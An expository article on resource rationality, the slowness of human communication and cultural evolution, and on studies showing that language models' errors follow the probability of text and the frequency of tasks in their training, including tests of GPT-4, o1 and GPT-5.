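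The best reply is to set the penalty for further thinking before looking at the behaviour, or to change it and see what happens. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues took the second approach with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their first guess. If people stop adjusting a guess when further adjustment isn't worth the effort, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. The researchers varied the two penalties separately and confirmed both predictions. A theory that could only explain errors after the fact would not have predicted when they would grow. The experiments are weaker evidence that people balanced time against accuracy ideally, because many imperfect rules would produce changes in the same directions.

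Some errors don't seem to come from saving mental effort. In the 1950s, Leon Festinger and colleagues studied a group whose leader had predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on a particular date. When no flood came, several members became more committed to their beliefs. Giving up the prophecy would have taken little computation, so a researcher explaining this case would need to consider how much the belief mattered to them.

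In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepts the approach as a research method but rejects it as a standard for how people ought to think. In a reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) emphasise the method, which they say can help explain why thinking differs between people and changes over time. The claim about method is safer, because a good fit between behaviour and a resource-limited model helps explain the behaviour but doesn't prove that the person could not reasonably have done better.

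### How far AI escapes the limit

A machine's capacity can be expanded in ways a brain's can't, but each calculation still takes time and money. Griffiths mentions driving and healthcare as areas where machines have to respond quickly. Reasoning models have made the trade-off a routine part of using AI, because the text they write before answering delays the answer and costs money.

*Exstill* (2026) describes how developers now sell reasoning as an adjustable setting. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models choose a level of effort from "none" to "max", and pay for the reasoning tokens as well as the answer. GPT-5, released in 2025, used a simple form of metareasoning when it sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on the request's complexity.

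An AI agent that reasons less to save money can be easier to influence. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as selecting one option in advance. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges. But in one condition, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, the extra reasoning could add hundreds or thousands of dollars to a monthly bill. A company on a tight budget might reasonably accept the worse decisions, just as the person in the example stops after two units of thought.

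There is also evidence that people and reasoning models spend more effort on the same problems. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of reasoning tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people took to answer the same questions. MIT News reported that the kinds of problems that took people longest also took the most processing. The correlation was 0.97 across seven types of task. Within a single type it averaged 0.57, so one measure accounted for about a third of the variation in the other.

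Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested problems whose difficulty is harder to tell from their form. People and models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations of what happened in between. One story began with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ended with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The right explanation was that his phone had rung during a performance. After Arthur controlled for question length, the correlations between the time people took and the number of tokens models used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. But DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, and R1's lead over it was not statistically significant.

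In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) doubt that reasoning tokens measure useful effort. When they varied how much reasoning another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote on six of de Varda's tasks, its accuracy barely changed on five. The model also wrote roughly as much reasoning when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which people find harder. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from training examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

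Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, also found that the effort setting made little difference to this model and a smaller version of it. They concluded that the setting mainly limits how much the models can write, and that the models learn during training how to divide effort between problems. But in 47 of 48 comparisons between harder and easier arithmetic, the models wrote more for the harder problems, though some differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The large cost increases for GPT-5 also suggest that an effort setting can have a much larger effect than it did on these two models.

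The pattern does not show that models and people face the same constraints. DeepSeek trained R1 to reach correct answers without penalizing long ones, so R1 may write more on hard problems because they take more steps. A person who keeps thinking about one problem can't use the same brain for other things, while R1's developer can start another copy. Machines also trade off effort against accuracy, but their owners can often ease that trade-off by paying for more computing power.

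### What people's choices reveal about their preferences

If people make mistakes because they are saving effort, their choices are imperfect evidence of what they want. A person who takes the first of 40 insurance plans may like that plan, or may not want to spend a weekend reading about the other 39. An observer who assumes that the person compared all 40 may infer the wrong preferences.

Bayes' rule shows how much to conclude from a choice. Suppose an observer starts out thinking a person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and the person will 80% of the time pick the one they prefer. After seeing one choice, the observer should be 80% confident that the person prefers the chosen option. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would be certain. A second choice of the same option would raise the proper confidence to about 94% if the mistakes were independent. If a website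 preselects that option every time, though, the second choice adds much less evidence.

The effort a person spends on a choice is also evidence of their preferences. If a default takes an hour to change, changing it is strong evidence that they care, but accepting it reveals little. To use this evidence, the observer has to know how much effort the choice requires. Otherwise the same behaviour could reflect a weak preference or a decision that takes a lot of effort, which is another form of the objection about suitable costs. Even a perfectly considered choice may be ambiguous because, as *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out, options can differ in thousands of features at once, so one choice rarely shows which of them mattered.

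This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an AI system to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends resource rationality to engineers because it builds realistic limits into predictions of human behaviour. A forward model predicts choices from preferences, and an inverse model infers preferences from choices, so a mistake about how people decide can make both inaccurate. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), some AI safety proposals have adopted resource rationality for this reason. Another difficulty is that people may not have fully consistent preferences.

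### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues, including Griffiths, tested what language models assume about human decisions by asking them to predict what people had picked in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $7. The second gamble has an expected value of $3.50, so a person who maximised expected winnings would take the $5.

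When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the choices that would maximise expected winnings, and at a moderate 0.61 with what people actually chose. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the choices that would maximise winnings. Without step-by-step reasoning, models predicted less rational behaviour but still predicted people's choices poorly.

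The researchers also asked models to rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested a preference. Someone who takes one blue sweet over a bag of several others probably likes blue sweets a lot, while someone who takes one electric shock over several has revealed much less. GPT-4o's ranking for sweets had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the model's answers resembled people's judgements of one another more closely than their behaviour. This may be why an unrealistic simulation of a person can seem convincing. The researchers did not ask people to predict the gambles, however, so the study can't show whether they would have made the same mistake there.

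A later test uses a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess 33. If everyone reasoned that far, the best guess would be 22, and with unlimited reasoning it would fall to 0. Real people usually stop after a step or two. If their average is 36, a player who guesses 24 beats one who follows the logic all the way to 0.

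Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, studied how language models play games of this kind. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logical their opponents were, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding, though a model might also guess low because it solved the game in the standard way without considering its opponents. In an experiment described in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, so people may be better than models at adjusting to their type of opponent.

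*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to make their own choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the choices that would maximise expected winnings, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. The gambles resembled classic ones in which people often fail to maximise expected winnings, so the gap would probably be smaller for everyday decisions. Comparisons between versions of the same models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference.

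These results don't show what a model would predict about people, because a model that maximises its own winnings could still correctly predict that people won't maximise theirs. Developers can also train models on records of human decisions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites progress in predicting human behaviour with and without such training, but cautions that a model can make the same choices as people through a different process.

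## How limited communication shapes language, teaching and culture

If people could pool everything they know, they could overcome the limits of a short life and a small brain, but one brain cannot copy its contents into another. Griffiths points out that being eaten by a tiger need not be a disaster for an intelligent system that can transfer its experience to another copy of itself. When a tiger eats a person, what that person learned is lost unless they had already passed it on.

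Passing on what a brain has stored is slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts an upper bound of 500 trillion bits on what a brain could store, allowing 5 bits for each of its 100 trillion connections. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister think the true amount is far smaller. Reading out the full 500 trillion bits at the normal speed of speech, about 39 bits a second, would take roughly 400,000 years, and the listener would have no way of adjusting their own connections to match.

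### The speed of speech and thought

The figure of 39 bits comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 European and Asian languages, and calculated

bits per second = bits per syllable × syllables per second.

A syllable carries more bits if it is harder to predict from the one before it in the same word. Basque averages 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese 8, so a Basque speaker needs about eight syllables to convey as much as a Vietnamese speaker does in five. People tend to speak faster in languages with less informative syllables, so the languages studied differed less in bits per second than in syllables per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* suggests that the brain may have an optimal rate for processing language. The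 recordings are only indirect evidence, because the researchers measured what speakers produced, not what listeners took in.

Zheng and Meister estimate a lower rate, about 10 bits a second, for human behaviour in general. They count only the choices that matter to a task. A fast typist copying a manuscript strikes ten keys a second, and each character of English adds only about one bit because the preceding text makes it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A memory champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in 226 / 12.74 ≈ 18 bits a second. Measured the same way as typing, speech carries about 13 bits a second. Much of the gap between 13 and 39 exists because Coupé and colleagues did not subtract the predictability that comes from grammar and topic.

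The estimate of 10 bits a second depends on what counts as part of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly to argue that the visual system learns only a few bits from the scenes it is exposed to, which doesn't show how much information staying upright requires. Their table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, so 10 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

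The conscious rate is probably more relevant to communication, since people can't put most of what they know about balance into words. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to overcome the slowness of fingers with a brain implant. Zheng and Meister predict that he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone. Their evidence on memory and perception suggests that thought itself is the bottleneck, in which case they may be right, but nobody has yet built a direct link between brains that could test this.

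### Teaching, talking and specialising

Teaching makes better use of a slow channel because the teacher can choose what to send. Suppose a fruit comes in 100 sizes and is safe to eat only above a certain size. A learner who tests fruit at random needs 150 tests on average to find both the largest unsafe size and the smallest safe one. A learner who chooses each test to halve the remaining possibilities needs about seven. A teacher who knows the cut-off can show the learner just two fruits, the largest unsafe one and the smallest safe one. Two examples are enough only if the learner already expects a cut-off in size, so good teaching depends on the learner's inductive bias.

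Language lets people learn about a danger without encountering it, and writing lets them learn from people who have died. Griffiths notes that a human Go player can draw on more than one lifetime of play because earlier generations recorded and discussed their games.

Division of labour reduces how much each person has to learn. If ten trades take 5,000 hours each to master, one person would need 50,000 hours to learn them all, but a specialist needs only 5,000. The specialists then have to coordinate, which gets harder as the group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so a large group can't rely on everyone talking to everyone else. Griffiths sees corporations and scientific journals as institutions that help people combine their work despite this limit.

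### How a language becomes regular

Language eases the limit on communication but is also shaped by it. Children hear only a small sample of the sentences their language allows, so its patterns survive only if children can work them out from that sample. Researchers study this through iterated learning, in which a person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way.

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested whether iterated learning makes a language more regular. They made up random words for 27 pictures, which combined three colours, three shapes and three kinds of motion. The first participant studied about half of the words and then named all 27 pictures. The next participant studied about half of the first one's answers, and so on through ten people. The researchers ran four of these chains. The participants were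 only trying to reproduce the language they had seen, and none of them guessed that they were learning from one another.

The languages became much easier to learn. By the end of some chains, participants gave every picture the same name as the person before them, even though they had studied only half of the names. They could do so because the number of words had fallen from 27 to between two and five, and the remaining words followed a pattern. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that moved in a spiral.

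A language with so few words is easy to learn but can't express much. Kirby and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with one change. If a participant used the same word for several pictures, the next participant saw it with only one of them. The languages in this second experiment ended with 12 to 23 words and also became easier to learn. In one, nearly every word had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion. A learner of a language built this way can name all 27 pictures after learning nine parts. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten motions, 30 parts would replace 1,000 separate words.

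The participants were adults who already spoke a language built from meaningful parts, so they may have brought the habit with them. However, earlier computer simulations had produced similar structure in learners with no such experience. The researchers also had to add the pressure to keep words distinct, because difficulty in learning made the languages simpler but did not, on its own, make them useful. In real life, the need to be understood would supply that pressure.

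### Culture as a particle filter

Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could discover. Griffiths models it with a particle filter, a method computers use to approximate Bayes' rule when they can't keep track of every hypothesis. With any number of hypotheses, each new piece of data dₙ changes the probability of a hypothesis h as follows:

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(dₙ | h) × p(h | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁).

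The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A particle filter represents these probabilities by a limited number of guesses, or particles. In the cultural version, each person is one particle and holds a single hypothesis.

Suppose ten people in a fishing village have three theories about when the herring arrive. Six go by the full moon, three by the wind and one by the water temperature. The model then runs as follows.

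1. The herring arrive, and everyone sees the date.
2. Each person receives a weight equal to the probability their theory gave to that date.
3. Ten newcomers each choose someone to learn from, with a chance proportional to that person's weight.
4. The newcomers adopt their teachers' theories and replace the older generation, and the process repeats the next time the herring arrive.

| Theory | People who hold it | Probability it gave to the date | Total weight | Expected number in the next generation |
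|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Wind | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Water | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |

The water theory has 0.8 of the total weight of 2, so 40% of the newcomers should adopt it. Bayes' rule would give it the same probability, starting from 10%. If the next arrival favours the theories in the same proportions, the expected shares become 7% for the moon, 15% for the wind and 78% for the water. Nobody in the village has calculated a probability or considered all three theories, but the population has changed its beliefs roughly as an ideal learner would. Newcomers also benefit from earlier evidence without hearing about it, because it has already influenced which theories are common.

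A group of ten is a crude approximation, because chance affects who copies whom. If all three theories do equally well one year, the probability that no newcomer copies the only person with the water theory is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In a village of 100 where ten people hold that theory, the probability that no newcomer copies any of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Larger populations are therefore less likely to lose a good idea by accident. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used similar reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though other researchers dispute his account.

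The simple model cannot produce a theory that nobody holds, so invention has to come from outside it. The model also assumes that people copy success. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people mostly conformed to the majority, even very useful small innovations would never spread. With that kind of conformity, every newcomer to the village would adopt the moon theory.

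Copying successful people can also fail when success is hard to see. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for a long time. In the model, careful and careless cooks would have almost the same weight when learners choose whom to copy, so the careful method is safer if people copy it faithfully without judging each step.

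### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The manioc example bears on a disagreement about what made humans successful. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life based on knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals have evolved defences such as poison, shells and speed, which people overcome by reasoning about cause and effect, for example to design a trap. In *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* (2013), he adds that language fits this way of life because it lets people share what they have worked out.

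Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich reply in *The cultural niche* that people may be cleverer than other animals, but nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Boyd's essay *Culture* illustrates this with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. The men were intelligent and motivated, but they had not inherited the Inuit's knowledge of how to live there. The case is not a controlled test, since a large crew stuck in one place may have been harder to feed than small groups that moved around.

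In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment that better separates the two explanations. Participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each passed their last results to the next person in a chain. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of why hardly improved. Technology can therefore improve without anyone understanding it. But a wheel with four movable weights is easy to improve by trial and error, and reasoning may be more important for something like a boat.

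The two accounts overlap considerably, because Pinker also treats language and cooperation as central, and cultural evolution depends on people who can invent things and recognise improvements. They differ mainly in how much they credit individual reasoning.

### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans are specialised for culture, young children should be better than apes at learning from others before they are much better at reasoning about objects. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues checked this by giving the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution and following someone's gaze. Pika's team later adapted the tests for ravens.

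On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. If children simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should have scored higher on both.

In 2008, Frans de Waal and colleagues pointed out that the conditions were not quite equal. Humans tested all three species, so only the children were learning from a member of their own species. Unfamiliarity with humans can't have hurt the apes on every test, because the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical ones. But it could have hurt them more on the social tests, where they had to interpret or imitate a person. The children had also had more than two years of people talking to them and showing them things. The study is good evidence that children's and chimpanzees' abilities differ in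 pattern by that age, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference is inborn.

### If all vertebrates share the limits

Chimpanzees also have short lives, one brain each and no way to copy its contents, yet they have no schools or libraries. The three limits alone are therefore not enough to produce language and cumulative culture.

A plausible reply is that every vertebrate faces the problem, and that small differences allowed human ancestors to solve it in an unusual way. Suppose that each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fraction f of those it already has. The number of techniques eventually settles at

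1 / (1 − f).

A species that passes on half of its techniques will never have more than about two. At 90% the limit rises to ten, and at 99% to 100. A modest improvement in copying can therefore make a large difference to culture, which strengthens selection for good learners.

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* suggests that the initial differences between humans and other apes were only small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention, which feedback between genes and culture then amplified. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces the difference to a foraging way of life that made people depend more on one another and on shared knowledge. It treats humans' advanced social abilities as results of selection for culture rather than its original cause, partly because most of them also exist to some degree in other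 species. For example, chimpanzees can faithfully pass a method of opening a puzzle box from one animal to the next.

Computer simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* also suggest why the same limits can have different effects. Social learning became established only among agents of intermediate ability. Less capable agents did not behave reliably enough to be worth copying, and more capable ones could manage without it. Nobody has yet tested this prediction across species.

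In this reply, the limits are one part of the explanation and human history is another. The reply is hard to test because only humans have cumulative culture on this scale. If several unrelated species had developed it, biologists could check whether they shared a foraging way of life or unusual social tolerance, as they have compared food-storing birds.

### What machines can copy

Engineers can easily remove the communication limit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A network connection of 10 billion bits a second can copy it in under two minutes, whereas speech would take about 900 years. Copies can also learn in parallel. During training, developers usually run many copies of a model on different pieces of text, average the changes computed from each piece, and apply the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from everything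 the others have read. Griffiths concludes that AI systems need language and teaching only if their designers keep the agents separate.

Copying has drawbacks. If two networks started training from different random weights, averaging their weights usually produces a network that works badly, because a given weight does not play the same role in each. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so selective copying among them has little variety to work with.

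AI models' weights are easy to copy, but teams of AI agents in 2026 mostly exchange text. Each agent has its own instructions and record of its work, and sends the others messages or leaves them files. Much of an agent's internal information never reaches the others. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, represents each token with 8,192 numbers in each of its 80 layers. Each token it writes is one of about 128,000, so a token can carry at most 17 bits. In 2025 Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained converters that passed one model's internal state directly to another. With these converters, pairs of models were about 3% to 5% more accurate than when they exchanged text, and about twice as fast. But each pair needed its own converter, while almost any language model can read text, as can a person checking what the agents are doing.

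Agents that communicate by text can develop conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded both members of a pair if they chose the same letter from a list. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, but groups of 24 settled on one letter without a leader. Some letters won far more often than others, even when agents showed no preference for them at the start. A small group of agents that always chose a different letter sometimes overturned the convention.

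Whether a machine's language resembles a human one depends partly on its constraints. In human languages, common words tend to be short. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to invent a code, and the networks gave the most common meanings some of the longest messages. Messages for common meanings became short only when the researchers penalised length, which supports the idea that limits shape communication.

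Some evidence suggests that agents also divide up work. In 2024 the company Altera placed groups of 30 language-model agents in villages in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different roles that nobody had assigned, such as farmer, miner and guard. Lasting roles did not develop when the researchers removed the component that tracked what other agents were doing. But the models were trained on many descriptions of villages, so the agents may have been imitating human society rather than discovering the advantages of specialising.

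In practical systems, designers or a lead agent usually assign the work. In a research system Anthropic described in 2025, one model planned a search and gave parts of it to several others. The system did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test. In early versions, the agents often duplicated each other's work because the lead agent's instructions were too vague. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On another test, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the system's advantage may have come from extra computation rather than specialisation.

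## Errors that follow from how language models are trained

Language models are free of many of the limits that shaped human minds, but their training brings problems of its own. McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about the errors that a system trained to predict the next word should make when people use it for other tasks, such as counting or decoding a message.

1. **Task frequency:** a model will be more accurate at a task that is common in its training text than at a rare task that is no more complex.
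2. **Output probability:** it will be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
3. **Input probability:** it will sometimes be more accurate when the question is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

Probability can be expected to matter when a model continues a story, because many continuations are acceptable. The predictions are more interesting for tasks that have one right answer and a simple procedure for finding it. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether or not the result is a sensible sentence, so a program written to do it would do equally well in both cases.

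### Why probability should matter

A language model that looks for the likeliest output, given an input, faces a problem that Bayes' rule splits into two parts:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) measures how well an output fits the input, and P(output) is the probability of the output regardless of the input. If a task has one right answer, P(input | output) should be zero for every wrong answer, and then P(output) can't change the result. But a model has to learn P(input | output) from examples, and its estimates are imperfect. If its estimate is slightly above zero for a wrong answer that is very common in text, the model can choose that answer over the right one.

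Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters. The evidence from the list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but 30 is five times as common in text as 29. The odds of 29 against 30 are then 3 × 1/5, or 3 to 5. If these are the only candidates, the model gives 30 a probability of 62.5% and answers 30. With a list of 30 letters and equally good evidence, the odds in favour of 30 are 15 to 1, so the preference for the more common number makes the correct answer more likely.

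| How strongly the list favours the true count | Probability of the right answer, 29 letters | Probability of the right answer, 30 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 66.7% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.5% | 99.98% |

These numbers are invented, but McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 30 both for a list of 30 letters and for one of 29. The table also shows why a better model would make fewer such errors even with the same bias towards 30. Once the evidence favours 29 by more than 5 to 1, 29 becomes the more likely answer.

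A preference for common answers can be reasonable. If people asked about lists of 30 letters five times as often as lists of 29, a model that couldn't distinguish the two would do best to guess 30. But people write "30" for many reasons, including rounding, so its frequency in text is a poor guide to the length of a list.

The other two predictions concern the accuracy of the estimate of fit. A model has seen fewer examples of a rare task, so its estimates will be less accurate. A rare input can cause the same difficulty, but only if the model has to learn about each input separately. For example, a model has to learn each public figure's birthday separately because nobody can work it out from the name, but a rule for shifting letters applies even to words the model has never seen. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected input probability to matter less often.

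The argument does not require a model to calculate either part of the equation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as an analysis at Marr's computational level, which covers the problem a system solves but not its method. The predictions are also not unique to models trained to predict the next word. McCoy and colleagues point out that output probability would probably affect any system that models text, and task frequency anything that learns from statistics. Confirming the predictions would therefore show that training shapes errors, but not that only next-word prediction would have this effect.

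### Tests on GPT-4 and other models of its time

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks in 2023. The 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The "embers" are the traces that next-word prediction leaves in a model's behaviour on other tasks.

To vary the output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled most of the words in the new sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

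One task was to decode such sentences from a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The usual shift was 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Another task was to translate English into Pig Latin, a children's code in which "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its variants differ only in the ending they add to words beginning with a vowel. In a large collection of internet text, the researchers found 68 examples of the most common ending and 8 of the rarest one in use.

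| Effect | Task | GPT-4's accuracy in the likelier or commoner case | In the less likely or rarer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task frequency | Translating into a variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task frequency | Joining the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
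| Task frequency | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input probability | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Sorting numbers helps test whether models do worse on rare tasks only because those tasks are harder. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, but writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the direction does not always make sorting harder.

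In another check, GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Complexity can't explain this, since 2 lies between 1 and 3. A better explanation is frequency, because writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. But frequency doesn't explain all the results, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did worse with it than with 1 or 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents, which outsiders can't check. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method.

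GPT-4's wrong answers are further evidence for the theory. When the correct message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On sentences with one odd word like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary version more often than the right one. In one case with a shift of 10, GPT-4 replaced a sentence about a university professor with a speech from *Hamlet*. If a model can extract almost nothing from the input, then under the equation its answer depends almost entirely on how probable the output is, and famous quotations are very probable text.

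Input probability mattered little on most tasks, as the researchers had predicted, but it had a large effect on all five models when they had to recall public figures' birthdays.

The researchers usually asked for an answer without intermediate steps, because they only needed to compare cases. When they let GPT-4 work through shift ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose, but the same differences between cases remained.

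### The first model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks on a preview of OpenAI's o1 released that September. The model was one of the first reasoning models, and it was a stronger test because OpenAI had trained it for more than next-word prediction.

On the original tests, task frequency had almost no effect on o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, it sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. With ciphers, it decoded ordinary sentences about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, but did worse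 at 12 when the sentences were unlikely.

Output probability still had a large effect. On the cipher with a shift of 13, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but o1's gap of 45 percentage points is slightly wider than GPT-4's 38.

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses can indicate how difficult a task is for it, even when it gets everything right. On all four tasks that varied the output probability, o1 tended to write more before giving an unlikely answer. It also wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though its accuracy was nearly equal on the two. But on three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, it wrote about the same amount for both.

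McCoy and colleagues propose two reasons why o1 still had a bias toward likely text. The model generates its reasoning as text, so the bias can enter at any step. The model may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions look. This often helps, because people rarely encode nonsense, but it can lead the model astray when the right answer is nonsense. OpenAI did not reveal o1's reasoning, so the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

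### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. Later studies cover related questions, but mostly with different tasks and models that have since been surpassed.

The closest test of the theory is in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026). They gave three small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string is no evidence for any particular shift, so a model without preferences would give every shift the same probability. Each model favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. This is more direct evidence that models have preferences of the kind the theory requires. But if the frequency of each shift in text were the only cause, models trained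 on similar text should have similar preferences, so other differences between the models probably matter too.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested how language models handle unfamiliar tasks by choosing the tasks at random. In one test, a simple hidden rule labelled each letter in a sequence 0 or 1, for instance according to whether the number of a's so far was even. The model saw 29 labelled letters and had to label the thirtieth. A very basic program that found earlier occurrences of the last five symbols and copied what came next was right 93.5% of the time. GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time, and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, 74.7%.

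When the researchers explained what type of rule to use, GPT-5's score rose to 96.7%, about as high as any method could score. GPT-5 could therefore apply this type of rule but was poor at discovering that it needed one. On another test, which involved completing an unfinished sequence, the best explanation raised GPT-5's score only to 87.5%, still below the basic program's. The study tested GPT-5 on only 30 random rules because of the cost, but the differences between its scores and the program's were statistically significant.

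Altering famous puzzles is another way to test the effect of familiarity. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one easy with small changes. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

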